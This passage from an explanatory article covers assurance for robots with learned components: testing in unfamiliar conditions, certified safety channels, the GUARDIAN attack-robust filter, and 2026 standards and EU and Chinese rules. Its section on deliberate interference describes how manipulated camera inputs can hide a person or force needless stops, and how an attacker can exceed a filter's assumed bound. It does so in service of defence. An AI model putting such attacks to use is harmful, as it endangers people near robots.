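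The calculation needs enough trials at realistic moments. For example, the 12 broken-link trials on the humanoid described earlier show only that the chance of a fall is below about 22 percent, even assuming the trials are comparable. Engineers can also inject only the faults they have thought of, so the method works best for components that, unlike neural networks, have a short list of known ways to fail.

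### Testing in unfamiliar conditions

Engineers can instead test learned parts by varying the robot's surroundings. Koetsier (2026) argues in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished demonstration shows what a robot can do in ideal conditions, but not how it handles the rare, ambiguous conditions that determine whether it is safe. Erikk Cass of iMerit, whom Koetsier interviewed, gives the example of a home with children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects.

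A team testing the bench arm might use low sunlight, a reflective apron, a kneeling person and two people crossing paths. The team should choose conditions that the developers haven't used for training, and report the results for each one separately. Suppose a detector finds everyone in nine conditions but only 99 percent of people in the tenth, where they wear the reflective apron. Its average is 99.9 percent, but in a factory where everyone wears that apron, it would miss 1 percent of people, which is ten times its average miss rate.

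Cass thinks a company earns trust by showing that it learns from every failure and unexpected situation. This view is reasonable, though iMerit supplies data for training AI and so has a commercial interest in it. But learning this way conflicts with the testing arithmetic, because each round changes the system that built up the hours. A practical compromise is to keep a fixed set of difficult cases, rerun all of them after every update, and restart the count of hours for the part that changed.

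None of this gives a failure rate for conditions that nobody thought to test. SEVI's critic became much less reliable after fairly mild changes to its scene, and the changes in a home could be far bigger.

### A certified channel around a learned one

A designer needs to prove little about a learned component if it cannot prevent a stop. On the bench arm, a laser scanner, a safety-rated controller and the brakes would enforce the 0.68 m distance. The learned policy would plan the movements, and a learned monitor could slow the arm further, but neither could override the scanner. With the failure rates in the first table, the stopping function would fail dangerously 0.8 times in a million hours, regardless of the networks' outputs.

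This is the Simplex idea with separate sensors and hardware, and it seems the most convincing approach for existing robots. The safety argument is independent of the learned policy only while the arm's speed, payload and tools stay within the limits assumed in the argument.

The scanner can't distinguish a person from a trolley, so the arm stops for both. It also protects people only from hazards it measures, so it wouldn't stop the arm from handing someone a knife blade-first.

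A humanoid is harder to protect in this way because it needs power and active control to stay upright, which makes its balance controller part of the safety function. If that controller is a learned network, the safety argument has to cover the kind of component that engineers wanted to keep out of it. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that Digit 5's independent safety system is on board and can intervene without a cloud connection. That protects against a network outage, but a balanced stop still depends on the robot's legs and balance software.

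### Deliberate interference

Failure rates per hour assume that failures happen by chance. An attacker can look for the one situation in a million that deceives a robot and then recreate it every day, so a low rate in normal use is weak evidence of security.

Manipulated inputs can hide a danger, for example by making a person seem further away than they are, or make an empty space seem occupied and cause needless stops. These stops can block a road or give workers a reason to switch the protection off. Sárosi found that research on humanoid safety concentrates on physical safety and deals with cybersecurity less often.

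Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, present a safety filter for robots that estimate their position with a neural network. It doesn't try to detect attacks. The designer sets a number ε, the most by which an attacker could change any single input value, such as the brightness of a pixel. In each cycle:

1. The robot receives an observation, which someone may have altered.
2. A verification program calculates the lowest and highest estimates that the network could produce for any observation within ε of the one received.
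3. The filter widens this range by the network's ordinary error. The result is a box of possible states that must contain the true one.
4. The filter checks the proposed command against every state in the box, using the reachability value V. If even the worst next state has V ≥ 0, the command goes through. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the command with the best worst-case result.

The second step is possible because a network consists of many simple operations. If one of them computes 2a − 3b and each input can change by at most 0.01, the output can change by at most 0.05. The program calculates such bounds for each operation in turn, using straight lines above and below any curved function. The final range is certain to contain every possible estimate, though it may be wider than necessary.

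Suppose the bench arm's camera puts the person at 0.9 m, but altered pixels could have moved the estimate anywhere between 0.7 and 1.1 m. An ordinary error of 0.05 m widens the range to 0.65–1.15 m. At 1.0 m/s the arm needs 0.68 m, so the filter would brake, although the 0.9 m estimate alone would have let the arm continue.

### GUARDIAN's proof and its limits

Rober and colleagues prove that the robot never leaves its recoverable set if it starts there and two assumptions hold. First, the same direction of control must improve safety for all the states near the edge of the set. Second, the box must be small enough to stay within the region where this is true, except for any part so far inside the set that no single command could make the robot leave.

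For example, if an aircraft is taxiing along a runway and every position in the box is near the left edge, turning right is the safe choice for all of them, so the filter doesn't need to know the true position. If the box stretches from one edge to the other, no single turn is safe for every position and the proof fails. Engineers can check the assumption about control directions in advance, but the robot has to check the size of the box while it is moving.

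Rober and colleagues simulated this case with an aircraft moving at 5 m/s on a runway 20 m wide. The aircraft's network estimated its position from images of only 8 by 16 pixels. An attack steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, but with GUARDIAN it stayed on. At one point the box extended past the runway's edge, and the filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn. None of 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the observations left the runway. The calculation took about 0.03 s of each 0.1 s cycle.

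In a simpler simulation, Rober and colleagues compared GUARDIAN with three control barrier function filters that allow for measurement error. One filter broke the safety constraint, and the other two were more cautious than GUARDIAN. They acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair, because those filters aren't meant to resist attacks.

The method has limitations that matter for a real robot. The guarantee depends on knowing ε, and an attacker who covers the lens or substitutes a different image can exceed any small ε. The proof also covers only systems with a single control input. The method worked on a simulated vehicle with two inputs because the vehicle's motion could be split into two independent problems. The reachability table still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and all the results come from simulation.

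GUARDIAN also does little about needless stops. The filter allows for the largest permitted attack in every cycle, even when nobody is attacking, and becomes more cautious wherever the network is sensitive to small changes. An attacker who can't cause a collision might still keep the robot braking. For the bench arm, a laser scanner wired directly to the safety controller would be a simpler defence against altered camera images, although it has its own weaknesses.

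### The standards in late 2026

The rules are fairly settled for fixed arms and unfinished for robots that balance:

| Standard | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2:2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | Published |
| ISO 13849-1:2023 | Safety-related control systems | Published |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | AI and functional safety | Published as guidance |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance | Committee draft |
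| ISO 26058-1 | Other industrial mobile robots | Working draft |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft |

Because ISO 10218 is a harmonised standard, EU authorities presume that a robot built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. But it is listed under the Machinery Directive, which a new regulation will replace in January 2027. A manufacturer planning to launch a robot after that should check that the standard is also listed under the new regulation.

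The guidance on AI, TR 5469, divides AI technology into three classes. Existing functional-safety methods are enough for one class, need additions for another, and can't yet provide sufficient assurance for the third. It also discusses the arrangement described above, in which a conventional safety function surrounds an AI system. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements for a robot to meet.

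The older standards don't fully cover balancing robots. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. Agility was among those who proposed a new standard to fill the gap. Its development began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group.

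ISO's draft standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It does not cover homes or robots that a person steers entirely by remote control. A second part will cover installation. A project to adopt the standard in Europe began in March 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

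A committee draft still has to go through further consultation and voting. Agility expects the first customers to receive Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, so the robot will probably reach them before the standard is final. The other two drafts, both from ISO, are at an even earlier stage. One is for industrial mobile robots that don't need to balance, and the other, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, would set requirements common to industrial and service robots.

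### EU law from January 2027

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 makes it the main framework for machines with an AI safety function, such as a vision system that detects people. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that these machines could otherwise have needed separate assessments under the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act.

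The Machinery Regulation doesn't yet contain detailed requirements for AI. The text on EUR-Lex requires the European Commission to add the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, with effect by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI are available, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. The Regulation's general safety requirements apply in the meantime.

The new requirements will cover relatively few machines at first. According to the UK government's memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), they apply only if a machine meets two conditions. Its AI must serve a safety function, or the AI's failure must endanger people or property. AI that only improves performance or convenience doesn't qualify. The machine must also belong to a category for which the law provides assessment by an outside body,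 even if the manufacturer can avoid that assessment by following harmonised standards.

A learned detector that stops the bench arm when someone approaches would meet the condition about safety functions, but a learned policy that only sorts parts might not if a certified channel keeps its errors from hurting anyone. If regulators accept this reasoning, separating the learned policy from the certified channel would simplify the legal assessment as well as the technical one.

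The Regulation also contains cybersecurity requirements, and whether to delay them is in dispute. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) warned that companies might interpret some of the requirements differently because the requirements have to fit with other new laws. European trade unions opposed a delay. According to IBF Solutions, they argued that the hazards of remote access had been known since the 2006 directive, and that companies that had not yet prepared would not do so with more time.

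### Mandatory standards in China

China is considering mandatory standards for humanoids. In August 2026, Xinhua reported a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028, on subjects including testing and safety. On 2 December, 周 and 张 (2026) reported in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that the industry ministry was about to consult on plans for nine mandatory national standards. One, on ethics, would require a user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. The other eight include standards on electrical and mechanical safety. The consultation, from 3 to 9 December, is about whether to start developing these standards, so they are still some way off.
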